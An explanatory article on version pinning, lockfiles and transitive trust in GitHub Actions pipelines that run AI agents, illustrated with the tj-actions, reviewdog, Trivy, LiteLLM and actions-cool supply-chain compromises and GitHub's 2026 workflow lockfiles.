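# Version pinning and transitive trust for AI agent components in automation pipelines

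## What is a pin, and what does an agent in a pipeline depend on?

Version pinning means specifying the exact version of a software component so that later runs use the same one. This specification is called a pin. Programmers pin versions because most of the software they run consists of components that other people wrote and continue to change. Those components depend on further components, called transitive dependencies, so a team also relies on everyone who can change those, including people it has never heard of. This reliance is called transitive trust.

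An AI agent, here meaning a language model that works through a task by calling tools, depends on more than ordinary code. It also needs written instructions, tool descriptions, and usually a model that runs on the provider's computers. Pinning was developed mainly for code. Some of these other parts can't be pinned, and pinning others fixes less than it seems to.

### How a pipeline runs other people's code

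An automation pipeline is a set of jobs that start automatically when something happens to a software project. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, the service for this is GitHub Actions. According to GitHub's introduction to the service, an event, such as a new commit (a saved change to the project) or a newly opened issue (a bug report, question or request), starts a workflow. The workflow is a text file in the repository, which stores the project's files and their history. It lists one or more jobs, each made up of a series of steps. Each step runs either a script or an action, which is a reusable component packaged for others. The machine that runs the jobs is called the runner.

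A workflow calls an action with a line that gives the action's owner, repository and, after an @ sign, a reference. For example, `actions/checkout@v6` calls an action that copies the project's files onto the runner. The runner looks up what "v6" points to, downloads that code and executes it. GitHub-hosted runners are clean virtual machines that last for only one job, so the lookup happens again on every run. The code can therefore differ from one run to the next even if the team has changed nothing.

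The job also holds a token for acting on the repository and any passwords and keys the team has stored as secrets. According to GitHub's security guidance, one compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository and might be able to write to the repository. Attackers exploited this access in March 2025 by moving the tags of a popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, to malicious code.

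### Names that move and names that stay

Git, the version control system underneath GitHub, has three common ways to refer to a state of the code. A branch is a named line of work, such as "main", that moves to each new commit. A tag is a label that a maintainer attaches to one commit, usually to mark a release, and can later move or delete. A commit hash is a 40-character string that Git computes from the commit's content and history, so the hash changes if the content does. Branches and tags are called mutable references because their owner can point the same name at a different commit.

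Some tags are supposed to move. By convention, an action's author gives every release a full version tag, such as `v1.2.0`, and keeps a short tag, `v1`, on the newest compatible release. GitHub's instructions for authors include the command that forces the tag onto a new commit. Houwing (2026) points out in *What should @v1 mean?* that the runner does not apply this convention and uses whatever `v1` points to. If the author publishes `v1.2.0` but forgets to move `v1`, everyone using `v1` keeps running `v1.1.3`, and nothing alerts them or the author.

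Much other code arrives through package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, which store packages under a name and a version number. Together, the name and number identify a registry version, which normally keeps pointing to the same file after publication. The name alone is less reliable because owners can transfer or remove packages, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They cite the removal of left-pad, a small package, from npm in 2016, which broke thousands of builds.

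A lockfile extends the pin to the whole dependency tree. The programmer gives a loose requirement, such as "any compatible version", and a tool picks specific versions. The lockfile then records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency so that later builds use the same ones. Package managers have worked this way for years, but GitHub Actions did not until GitHub (2026) made workflow lockfiles generally available on October 28.

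A software bill of materials (SBOM) looks similar to a lockfile, but it only describes what went into the software, while a lockfile affects what the next build fetches. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published with partner agencies in July, defines an SBOM as a nested, machine-readable inventory of the ingredients of a piece of software. The new edition adds a hash for each component to the minimum contents.

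Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. This matters because people mostly run finished programs, not source code. A hash can pin a finished program, but unless the build is reproducible, users have to trust the builder's claim that the program came from the published source.

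### When is a reference stable?

People use "pinned" loosely, for `v1`, `1.4.2` and a commit hash alike. Ristea and Mavroudis give a stricter definition. Their concern is AI evaluation, where a safety finding is attached to a model name and the system behind that name then changes, but the definition applies to any name.

They start from a resolution *r*, which maps an identifier *i* to a configuration *s*, or to nothing (written ⊥) if the identifier leads nowhere. A context *C* is a set of circumstances in which people use the identifier: a time window, a group of users, a jurisdiction, or some combination. Then *i* is stable over *C* if every observation in *C* resolves to the same configuration:

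stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds when there is one *s* such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

Suppose an author's `v1` tag points to release 1.1.3 on Monday, and on Thursday the author publishes 1.2.0 and moves the tag to it. Then *r*("v1"; Tuesday) is 1.1.3 and *r*("v1"; Friday) is 1.2.0. The tag is stable from Monday to Wednesday but not over the whole week. The branch "main" is stable only between commits, which may be an hour apart on a busy project. The commit hash of release 1.1.3 gives every user the same code on all of these days.

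Even a hash can stop resolving if the owner deletes the repository. Strictly, this is also instability, because ⊥ is a different result from *s*. But in practice it is milder than a moved tag, because the job fails with an error instead of continuing with different code.

Ristea and Mavroudis define a reference as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, so someone has to judge what belongs to the configuration and which differences are material. The hash of an action fixes the files in that action's repository. But if one of those files is a script that downloads the newest release of another program, as is very common with agents, the code that runs in the job can change even though the hash still refers to the same files.

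Pinning a dependency also doesn't show that it is safe, since a pin on malicious code delivers that same code every time. GitHub (2026) gave this caution when it previewed its lockfiles, and said teams should review a dependency before locking it.

### An agent that sorts new issues

Coding agents used to wait for a developer to give them a task. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) describes agentic workflows, in which a developer specifies a recurring task once and an agent carries it out automatically, on a schedule or whenever a certain event occurs. *Meet the Workflows* (2026), by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, calls issue triage the "hello world" of agentic workflows and includes a complete example, in which the agent reads unlabelled issues, researches each in the code, applies a label such as "bug" or "question", and leaves a comment explaining the choice.

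A team might set up such a triage agent for its public repository. When somebody opens an issue, GitHub starts the workflow, and the runner fetches an agent action at `v1`. The action installs a command-line program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The tools come from two MCP servers, which are programs or services that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard. One starts on the runner from a package at "latest" and gives access to the project's issues. The other is a hosted service that searches the product's documentation. The program loads a prompt file with the team's instructions and a skill, which is a folder of written guidance (often with scripts) for one kind of task. A team member copied this skill from somebody else's repository. The program sends all this to a model that it selects by an alias, a name without a date or version.

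| Part | Who can change what the next run gets | Would the team's repository show the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | Anyone with write access to the team's repository | Yes, as a commit |
| Agent action at "v1" | The action's owner, or anyone who takes over the owner's repository | No |
| Command-line program installed at start | Its publisher, with a new release; the action's owner, by selecting another version | No |
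| Local MCP server at "latest" | Its publisher | No |
| Hosted MCP server | The company that operates it | No |
| Skill copied from another repository | Anyone with write access to the team's repository; the original author cannot reach the copy | Yes for edits to the copy, no for later fixes to the original |
| Prompt file | Anyone with write access to the team's repository | Yes, as a commit |
| Model alias | The model's provider | No |

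Five of the eight parts, including the program that runs the agent and the model that makes its decisions, can change with no record in the repository. The combination is stable over a context only if every part is.

Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the manual for running its coding agent in workflows, refers to the company's action as `v1` throughout and explains that a workflow that names no model gets the program's default. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, that company's action also installs a command-line program before it runs the agent. The action has a setting for the program's version, and leaving it blank installs the latest release, according to *The Official Codex GitHub Action* (2026), a guide on a personal site. A team that leaves it blank could therefore pin the action by commit hash and still receive a new agent program whenever OpenAI publishes one. Google's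 equivalent accepts "latest", "nightly", a version number, a branch, a tag or a commit for its Gemini program, according to the copy of its settings on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages. The choice between a mutable and a fixed reference is thus made in a setting that a hurried team will leave unchanged.

Real triage workflows mix fixed and movable references. *Claude Issue Triage*, a workflow copied on Glama, a directory site for MCP servers, pins both of its actions to full commit hashes but specifies the model only as "opus". Another workflow of the same title on Glama uses its agent action at "beta" and starts its MCP server from a container image (a program packaged with its environment) tagged `sha-7aced2b`. The publisher named this hash-like tag after a commit, but whoever owns the image can attach the same tag to a different image.

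The skill's row applies only if the skill is copied into the team's repository. Anthropic's manual also shows a workflow that installs a skill from a plugin collection at the start of each run, using an address that contains no version. The collection's owner would then control the skill, and changes to it would not appear in the team's repository. A copied skill, however, does not receive corrections made to the original. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, conclude from a study of GitHub's agentic workflows that developers should account for how copied or referenced workflows evolve. They also found that tasks, outputs, constraints and process instructions, all written in prose, each appeared in over 93% of the workflows they labelled, so editing a sentence in a workflow file is a change to the program.

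Every run also takes in the text of an issue, which is not in the table because it has no version. By default, Anthropic's action does not run on an issue from someone without write access to the repository. A triage agent for the public has to lift that restriction, as the Glama workflow with the "opus" model does for all users, so the agent reads text that anyone can write.

### Content, promise, monitoring

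Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish three reasons to believe that a name will lead to the same thing tomorrow, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Some references, such as a commit hash, are determined by the content they point to. To put other code behind the same hash, an attacker would have to construct a second valid Git object with an identical hash, and access to the owner's account doesn't make that easier. The team therefore doesn't have to trust the owner not to point the reference at different code, but it still has to trust the code it pinned.

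The owner may instead promise not to change it. A full version tag such as `v1.2.0` relies on this promise, as does a model snapshot, a dated model name that the provider presents as fixed. Whether providers keep this promise has to be measured. The promise fails if the owner breaks it, makes a mistake or has their account stolen. GitHub recommends using tags only from creators one trusts, and warns that even then an intruder in the repository could move the tag.

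A platform can enforce the promise. GitHub (2025) announced immutable releases, whose tag and files nobody can change or delete after publication. Adoption has been uneven. On November 29, 2026, Houwing checked the repositories of six widely used actions and found that all six still had published releases without this protection. In `actions/checkout`, all 58 visible releases lacked it, including the latest. This does not show that anyone moved those tags, only that their owners still could.

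`v1`, "latest" and model aliases are not pins, because their owners promise to move them. A user who relies on one is trusting the owner's judgement about each future version. That can be reasonable, for instance to receive security fixes quickly.

The remaining ground is that someone monitors what the name delivers. An outside party can send a hosted model the same test questions at intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that this yields a probability, which improves with the number of questions, and that a provider who knows the questions could tune a changed model to pass. Monitoring also detects a substitution only after it happens, whereas a hash prevents it. By then, the triage agent may already have run on the changed part with the job's credentials. Still, for a hosted MCP server or a hosted model, monitoring is the only one of the three that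 a team can set up without the operator's cooperation.

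## How did moved tags spread malicious code through build pipelines?

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a code change has modified, so that a workflow can, for example, run only the relevant tests. On March 14, 2025, attackers moved its version tags to malicious code, and workflows that called the action by tag ran that code the next time they started. The attackers reached the action through two other open-source projects, first SpotBugs and then reviewdog, stealing a credential from each that gave them access to the next project.

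### The chain of stolen tokens

Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, a report by the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the route backwards with help from the maintainers whose accounts the attackers had misused. Most of the credentials were personal access tokens, which let a program act on GitHub as the person who created them. The hops were these:

1. **Into `spotbugs/sonar-findbugs`, with no credential at all.** SpotBugs is a tool that finds bugs in Java code. In November 2024 a maintainer put a personal access token into one of this repository's workflows to get around a technical problem. The workflow's trigger gave secrets even to runs that a stranger had set off by opening a pull request (a proposed change). On December 6 the attackers opened one and collected the token.
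2. **Into `spotbugs/spotbugs`, with the SpotBugs maintainer's token.** On March 11, 2025, the attackers used it to invite a throwaway account into the project's main repository. Two minutes later this account pushed a branch with a workflow that gathered the repository's secrets, and deleted the branch within a second.
3. **Into `reviewdog/action-setup`, with a reviewdog maintainer's token.** This maintainer also worked on SpotBugs, and the token was among the secrets stolen there. With it the attackers pointed the `v1` tag of action-setup, which installs an automated code review tool, at a malicious commit.
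4. **Into `tj-actions/changed-files`, with the token of that project's bot account.** One of the project's own workflows ran the action tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which in turn ran action-setup. The malicious code there exposed the bot's token, which could write to changed-files.
5. **Into `coinbase/agentkit`, with the bot's token again.** Agentkit is a toolkit for AI agents from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and one of its workflows called changed-files at `v39`. The attackers needed no Coinbase credential. They moved a tag to a commit written for this one target, and at 15:10 UTC on March 14 the workflow fetched it and leaked a token with write access to agentkit.

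The reviewdog tag pointed to malicious code for less than two hours, and the attackers left few traces. Unit 42 explains that GitHub does not record tag changes in the audit log of organisations on its free plan. The malicious commit came from a fork, a copy of the repository under another account. GitHub lets people reach a fork's commits through the original repository, so a tag in the original can point to code that is not in any of its branches.

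The attackers held the first token for three months before they used it. Agentkit's workflow had begun to use changed-files only on March 7, and Unit 42 suggests that the attackers may have been watching the action's users until a valuable target appeared. A Coinbase maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37 on March 14, after a researcher's warning, and Coinbase says the attack did no damage to the project. Twenty minutes later, the attackers targeted the action's other users.

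### All the tags at once

At 16:57:45 UTC, the attackers pointed all 361 of the action's version tags to the same malicious commit, according to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), a notice to a public security mailing list. A team that had stayed on `v1.0.0` for years then received the same code as a team on the newest release.

The commit carried the name of Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates, but Git accepts any author name and the commit had no verified signature. Unit 42 reports that the attackers added it to a pull request opened by the real bot, which the repository then merged automatically. Sharma (2025) reports in *Harden-Runner detection* that the commit was created outside the repository. Runners would have fetched it in either case because they followed the tags.

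Once on a runner, the code read credentials from memory and printed them in the build log, which anyone can usually read if the repository is public. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, discovered the attack when its monitoring tool detected a workflow contacting an unexpected address. It found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to a remote server. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 UTC on March 15 and restored a clean copy eight hours later. Until then, no workflow could download the action, whatever reference it used.

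Printing the secrets was an odd choice because it exposed the operation and meant the attackers had to collect the secrets from thousands of logs. Unit 42 lists this among its open questions.

### From 23,000 repositories to 218

Sharma's figure of more than 23,000 repositories covers those that used the action, whether or not they ran it that day. The much smaller number in later news coverage comes from the security company Endor Labs. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that Endor Labs examined the period from 16:00 UTC on March 14 to 14:00 the next day. It found 5,416 repositories that referenced the action, 614 that ran it and 218 that printed secrets in their logs.

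GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, did its own count and got a similar result. It found 1,104 workflow runs in the attack window, of which 276 showed signs of the malicious code. Fifteen of those had no secrets to leak, and the other 261 exposed 603 secrets. About 77% of the secrets were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job, which expire when the job ends or within 24 hours. The rest included keys for Amazon's cloud and passwords for Docker Hub, a registry of container images.

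These counts are probably somewhat low, because GitGuardian checked only public logs, and the owners of 256 runs had already deleted theirs, as the recovery advice recommended. Even so, most of the 23,000 escaped because no affected workflow happened to start in the 22 hours before GitHub removed the action. If the attackers had picked an action that runs every few minutes, or had gone unnoticed for a week, the same number of references would have produced far more leaks.

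### Who was safe, and for what reason

Some of the 614 repositories ran the action and leaked nothing because they had pinned it to an earlier commit. GitGuardian examined workflow changes from the previous six months and found that about 30% referenced the action by commit.

The date of the pin mattered because someone who looked up the hash behind a tag on the evening of March 14 would have pinned the malicious commit. In its March 2025 alert on the two compromised actions, CISA told organisations to look for every version of the action they had used since the start of March 12, well before the mass change of tags. The early start date makes sense because Coinbase received its malicious version before everyone else.

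Pinning also failed to protect users who reached the malicious code through another action. Five other reviewdog actions called action-setup at `v1`. If a user pinned one of these five to a commit hash, the runner would still download whatever `v1` pointed to, because the pinned file referred to action-setup by that tag. The maintainer's advisory, in the vulnerability database OSV (2025), therefore lists the five as compromised "regardless of version or pinning method".

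Unit 42's map of action-setup shows how far such dependence can reach. About 3,000 public repositories depended on it directly. The actions that used it had about 4,900 dependents, the next layer had 70,500, and the one after that had 160,000. Coinbase was two layers away from action-setup. These figures count possible victims, since a leak also required every reference along the way to be movable and every workflow to run at the right time.

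Pinning to a commit would have helped at only two points in the attack chain. If eslint-changed-files had pinned action-setup, the bot's token would have stayed secret and the attack would probably have stopped at reviewdog. If agentkit had pinned changed-files, Coinbase would have been safe. Pinning would not have prevented the thefts at SpotBugs, which came from a trigger that gave outsiders access to secrets and from tokens that worked on more than one project.

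### Trivy, March 2026

A year later, attackers did the same to Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, also publishes trivy-action, which runs the scanner in a workflow, and setup-trivy, which installs it. *20 Days Later* (2026), an analysis by the security company BoostSecurity, reports that over 10,000 workflows referenced trivy-action.

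Aqua Security's *Update* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow and stole a privileged token. The maintainers disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced their credentials over several days. Their GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials. BoostSecurity thought it more likely that the maintainers had never replaced the stolen token, but it published before finishing its investigation. The maintainers are better placed to know, though they too say only what could have happened.

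At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags in trivy-action and all seven in setup-trivy. They also published a malicious release of the scanner, 0.69.4. The release was available for about three hours, the setup-trivy tags were malicious for about four, and the trivy-action tags for about twelve.

The trivy-action attackers hid the change better than the tj-actions attackers had. They pointed each tag to its own forged commit, which copied the author, dates and message of the commit it replaced. The malicious code ran before the normal scan, so users still saw the output they expected. Aqua Security notes that mismatched dates were one sign of the forgery, since a commit dated 2021 could have a parent (the commit before it in the history) dated March 2026.

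Only the tag `0.35.0` stayed where it was. The maintainers had switched on GitHub's immutable releases on March 4, just before publishing that version, and they credit this protection. But Aqua Security's report also gives another explanation, which is that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers had built their forgeries, so replacing it would have been awkward. This second explanation makes the tag's survival weaker evidence that immutable releases protected it.

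GitHub's immutable releases feature also hindered the repair. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags, possibly because the attackers had published immutable releases after moving them. The maintainers deleted the tags but could not reuse the names, so they reissued most of the old versions with a "v" in front. Workflows that reference `0.34.0` now have to be edited to use `v0.34.0`.

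#### What a commit pin did here

Pinning trivy-action to a genuine recent commit protected users, but pinning it to a commit from before April 9, 2025, might not have, according to GitHub's advisory, because until then trivy-action called setup-trivy by a movable reference. A workflow pinned to one of those older commits ran a safe trivy-action, which fetched a malicious setup-trivy if the job started during the four-hour window. The maintainers had fixed the nested reference almost a year before the attack, but the older pins kept users on versions without the fix. GitHub's lockfiles, which came seven months after the attack, also record nested actions.

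The Trivy scanner needed a separate pin. A team that had pinned trivy-action to a commit but set its version option to "latest" would have received Trivy 0.69.4 during the three hours it was available.

Update bots could also spread the malicious code. In one project that referenced trivy-action by commit, Renovate detected the new commit on March 19 and opened a pull request to adopt it. The project's automatic checks ran on that pull request and executed the malicious action, even though the update had not been merged.

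The attackers also used a commit hash to disguise malicious code. To build the malicious release, they changed Trivy's release workflow so that it called `actions/checkout`, GitHub's own action, at a full hash, and gave the change a message about correct pinning. The hash belonged to a commit that was on none of that project's branches and that downloaded malicious source code into the build, but to a reviewer the change would have looked like good practice. Pinning only helps if the commit is legitimate, as BoostSecurity notes, and the project name in front of a hash does not prove that the project wrote the code.

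### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a common interface to many companies' language models. Its developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, on the automation service CircleCI, to check their code for vulnerabilities, but they had not pinned Trivy's version.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's two leaders, Dholakia and Jaff, say that as far as they understand it, during a scan a compromised Trivy read the credentials for publishing to PyPI, the Python package registry. On March 24, five days after the Trivy tags moved, attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the theft to Trivy, and links malicious releases of another package, telnyx, to the same exposure.

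A pin to an earlier Trivy release would have kept the malicious scanner out. Running the scan in its own environment would also have left the attackers much less to steal. Instead, all steps of the pipeline shared one environment that permanently held the publishing credentials, which a vulnerability scanner doesn't need.

The malicious LiteLLM code was released under new version numbers, and existing versions were unchanged, so a project pinned to 1.82.6 or earlier did not receive it. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of its official Docker image were also safe because that image pins its dependencies. Users whose requirements allowed any recent version were at risk, including some who did not know they had LiteLLM. The notice mentions AI agent frameworks and MCP servers as packages that could have installed it. If the triage agent's local MCP server depended on LiteLLM,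 it could have pulled in the malicious code within minutes of the upload, because it starts from "latest" on every run.

Reports differ on the scale. LiteLLM says the versions were live for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) cites an analysis of PyPI's public download data by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's times deserve more weight because it carried out the quarantine. The download rates differ less than the totals, at roughly 1,000 a minute for Hnyk and 780 for PyPI. One build server may download the same package many times a day, so neither total is a count of victims.

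PyPI also used its figure to estimate how many installs were unpinned. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so the malicious versions accounted for about 40 to 50% of the usual traffic, and PyPI concludes that this share was unpinned. The estimate assumes that traffic was average that morning. Hnyk's analysis similarly found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

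### Commits outside the history: actions-cool, May 2026

On May 18, 2026, attackers moved all 53 tags of actions-cool/issues-helper, an action that automates work on issues. Drawing on StepSecurity's analysis, Robert reports in *actions-cool/issues-helper* that the attackers created the 53 new commits between 19:10:24 and 19:13:40 UTC, which suggests they used a script. Seventeen minutes later they did the same to a sister action, maintain-one-comment, creating its 15 commits in 39 seconds.

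None of these commits belonged to any branch. Each had a message in the maintainer's usual style, announcing a build of the relevant version. A user who checked the main branch for suspicious changes would have found none, because the branch had not changed. The code again took credentials from the runner's memory, and this time sent them to a server. According to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Hijacks actions-cool Tags*, a malware campaign in the npm registry used the same server that week. Neither report identifies the credential that let the attackers move the tags.

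Pinning to a genuine earlier commit protected workflows completely in this case. Teams that had relied on a tag and wanted to switch to a pin afterwards could not safely look up the tag's current commit, the usual method, because every tag now pointed to malicious code. Robert advises these teams to replace any exposed credentials first, then take a hash from the main branch as it stood before May 18.

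## What do commit pins and lockfiles guarantee?

A commit pin guarantees that the runner downloads the same files for an action on every run. It covers only the action on that line of the workflow, not any other actions that action calls. In October 2026 GitHub released lockfiles that cover those as well. But neither a pin nor a lockfile controls what an action downloads after it starts, which is how agent actions commonly install the agent program.

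### How Git ties a hash to its files

Git stores a repository's contents as objects and uses a hash of each object as its key (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026, *Mutating the "Immutable"*). A file's hash depends on its text, a directory's hash depends on the hashes of its files, and a commit's hash depends on the top directory, the preceding commits, the author, the dates and the message. Changing one character in a file therefore produces new hashes for the file, its directory and the commit, but the old commit hash still identifies the old files.

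A Git tag only links a name to a commit's hash, so anyone with enough access can replace that hash. Git's documentation advises maintainers who have published a faulty version to release the correction under a new name. Otherwise, two people can have different code that they both call "version X".

Some maintainers move or delete tags after publishing them. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive copies of public repositories in Software Heritage, an archive of source code, and found 10.2 million tag alterations in about 189,000 repositories. Those repositories were only 0.41% of the ones with tags that they could compare over time. Most of the alterations were deletions, but about 626,000 were moves, and 68% of the moves changed the files behind the tag. The archive visits each repository only occasionally, so the count leaves out any tag that someone moved and restored between visits.

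Nixpkgs, a large collection of build recipes, stores a hash of the source code that each recipe expects. If the source has been altered, the build stops instead of using it, though a stored copy of the original can keep the package working. The study found 32 Nixpkgs packages that referred to altered tags, and seven of them had confirmed build errors.

A hash does not show who wrote the commit. In its security guide, quoted in the documentation of the pin-management tool *gh-act* (2025), GitHub tells users to check that a hash comes from the action's own repository and not a fork. The Trivy attackers put a full hash after the name `actions/checkout` and relied on people skipping this check.

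### Actions inside an action

Many actions are composite actions, which are lists of steps that can call other actions. Pinning a composite action fixes the text of its steps, but if one step calls `other/tool@v2`, that tag can still move, as the one inside the pinned reviewdog actions did in March 2025. The team can't change that call because it is in someone else's repository.

Semgrep's *Speedrunrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* (2026) describes how a team can deal with unpinned references inside third-party actions. An engineer at Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, required hash pins in about 350 of the company's repositories. When a third-party action contained unpinned references, the engineer could find a version that pinned them, propose the change to the action's author, or write a replacement. About ten repositories used `pre-commit/action`, which was last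 released in 2024 and called `actions/cache` without a pin, so the engineer replaced it.

### How many projects pin their actions?

*Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of action pinning. It covers 338,812 public repositories, downloaded in June 2025, that used GitHub Actions and had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 233,124 used third-party actions, meaning actions from someone other than GitHub or the repository's owner. Only 16.2% of those 233,124 repositories had pinned every third-party action they used.

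The share that pinned everything by hash must be lower, because the study also accepted tags from creators with GitHub's verified badge. The monitoring company Datadog reported in February 2026 that 4% of organisations pinned all their public actions by hash. This is a strict test, because an organisation fails it by using a single tag. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) also found widespread gaps in hash pinning in workflows from Java, Python and C++ projects.

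Kubo and colleagues found that a repository's popularity, measured by stars, made almost no difference to whether it pinned, while each additional workflow file lowered the odds by about 3%. They also surveyed 102 developers about GitHub's security advice in general. Many of those who had not followed a recommendation had never heard of it, and about a quarter cited the burden of maintenance.

Even a project that pins its actions may do so on only one branch. Many projects keep separate release branches for older versions that people still use. In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked whether projects that had fixed a security weakness in a workflow on their main branch had also fixed it on their release branches. Where the weakness was an unpinned action, 91.6% of the relevant branches still had it. Some of these branches are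 surely abandoned, but in a sample covering all kinds of weakness, 53.7% of the vulnerable branches had received a commit in the past two years.

Lockfiles have the same problem, since a lockfile is also a file on a branch. Adding one to the main branch does not lock the workflows on release branches.

### From a pinning policy to a lockfile

In August 2025 GitHub gave administrators a setting that makes a workflow fail if it uses an action without a full commit hash. The setting also applies to nested actions, which made it hard to adopt. An engineer at Semgrep broke the first repository's workflows twice while adopting it, first because the pinning tool had skipped references to branches, and then because the company's own actions contained unpinned actions. The setting had no trial mode to list what would fail, and it allowed no exceptions for particular actions. Semgrep had to stop using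 one action, which produces signed records of how software was built, because it can't be referenced by hash.

GitHub acknowledged in its March 2026 roadmap that hashes were hard to manage at scale and that transitive dependencies remained opaque. It planned to add a `dependencies:` section to each workflow file, with the hash of every direct and nested action. The public preview, released on October 14, instead uses a separate file, `.github/workflows/actions.lock`, for the whole repository. The feature became generally available on October 28, on both free and paid plans.

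A team creates the lockfile with `gh actions-lock`, an extension to GitHub's command-line tool, and can add workflows to it one at a time. Administrators can make lockfiles mandatory with the "Require lockfile" policy. Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, updates the version number and the lockfile entry in the same pull request.

Van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, shows a workflow before and after the move to a lockfile. Each action originally had a 40-character hash, followed by a comment such as `# v7.0.1` for human readers. Runners ignore comments, so a hash labelled `# v7.0.1` could belong to something else. The tool put the tag back in the workflow, which makes it easier to read, and moved the hash to the lockfile. The lockfile records both the tag and the hash as data, so the tool can now check that they match.

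### What the lockfile contains

If the triage agent's workflow used only the agent action, its lockfile would look roughly like this. The owner, hash and numbers are invented, and the hash is shortened.

```yaml
version: 'v0.0.3'
workflows:
    '.github/workflows/triage.yml':
        - 'example/agent-action@v1'
dependencies:
    'example/agent-action@v1':
        ref: 'v1'
        commit: 'sha1-9c1e07...'
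        owner_id: 1234
        repo_id: 5678
```

The first line gives the file format version. Under `workflows`, the file lists each workflow the team has added and the actions it uses. Each entry under `dependencies` begins with the action's name and reference as they appear in the workflow, which GitHub uses to match the entry to the action.

In each entry, `ref` is the tag or branch the tool looked up, and `commit` is the hash it found, prefixed with the hashing method. The two numbers are GitHub's IDs for the owner's account and the repository. They guard against reused names because they no longer match if an owner deletes a repository and somebody else creates one with the same name.

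The lockfile also has entries for nested actions, so a team can pin the target of `other/tool@v2` even though it can't edit the line that calls it.

GitHub's documentation sets three rules for a workflow in the lockfile. Every action it uses must have an entry, the runner uses the recorded commit, and that commit must be reachable from the recorded tag or branch. A commit is reachable if the tag or branch currently points to it or to one of its descendants. A malicious commit that exists only in a fork would fail this test, as long as the tag or branch still points into the project's real history.

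When an author moves `v1` to a new release in the usual way, the old commit is part of the new one's history, so the locked workflow keeps running the old code. An attacker might instead move `v1` to a commit with an unrelated history. The locked workflow doesn't run the attacker's commit. Under a strict reading of the reachability rule, the job would stop, but according to GitHub's announcement, the recorded commit runs even if a tag moves.

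### What happens when the lockfile and the workflow disagree

A lockfile can stop matching its workflow by accident or through tampering. The developer re_taro_ (2026) tested such mismatches in November in *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか* ("what happens when the GitHub Actions lockfile and the workflow definition diverge"). The test repository had a correct lockfile on its main branch and one deliberate mismatch on each of seven other branches. Its workflow printed a line before and after calling `actions/checkout@v4.2.2` so that the log would show how far each job got. Pushes and pull requests gave the same results.

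| Mismatch | What GitHub did | Result of `gh actions-lock --verify` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow changed to `v4.2.1`, lockfile unchanged | Run did not start | `ref-changed`, `stale` |
| New action added to the workflow only | Run did not start | `not-pinned` |
| Lockfile entry changed to `v4.2.1`, workflow unchanged | Run did not start | `ref-changed`, `stale` |
| Hash replaced with that of the preceding commit | Ran the older commit | `tag-commit-mismatch` |
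| Hash replaced with one from another project | Job failed during setup | `unreachable-pin` |
| Unused entry added to the lockfile | Ran normally | `stale` |
| New workflow that is not in the lockfile | Looked up the tag and ran | `not-pinned` |

If a listed workflow uses an action that has no entry, GitHub blocks the run instead of falling back on the tag. The website shows an error with the name of the missing action, but GitHub's command-line tool shows only a general message about a problem with the workflow file, which could confuse teams that work mainly in the terminal.

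The job with the unrelated hash failed before its first step, with an error that GitHub could not find that version of `actions/checkout`. re_taro_ had taken the hash from `actions/setup-node`. The failure is weak evidence for the reachability rule, because GitHub can't fetch a commit that the action's repository doesn't have, with or without the rule. A commit from a fork of `actions/checkout` would be a better test, since GitHub makes fork commits available through the original repository.

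#### What someone could do by editing the lockfile

The older commit is the most useful case for an attacker. The workflow specified `v4.2.2`, but the runner used the code from just before that release. Someone who can edit the lockfile could therefore restore an old version that has a known vulnerability, while the workflow still shows the new version number. The reachability rule does not prevent this, because the old commit is part of the action's history.

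Someone with write access to the repository can usually do more damage by adding commands to the workflow itself, but editing the lockfile is attractive because it is less conspicuous. Reviewers expect hashes to change in a generated file, and few will look up what each one refers to.

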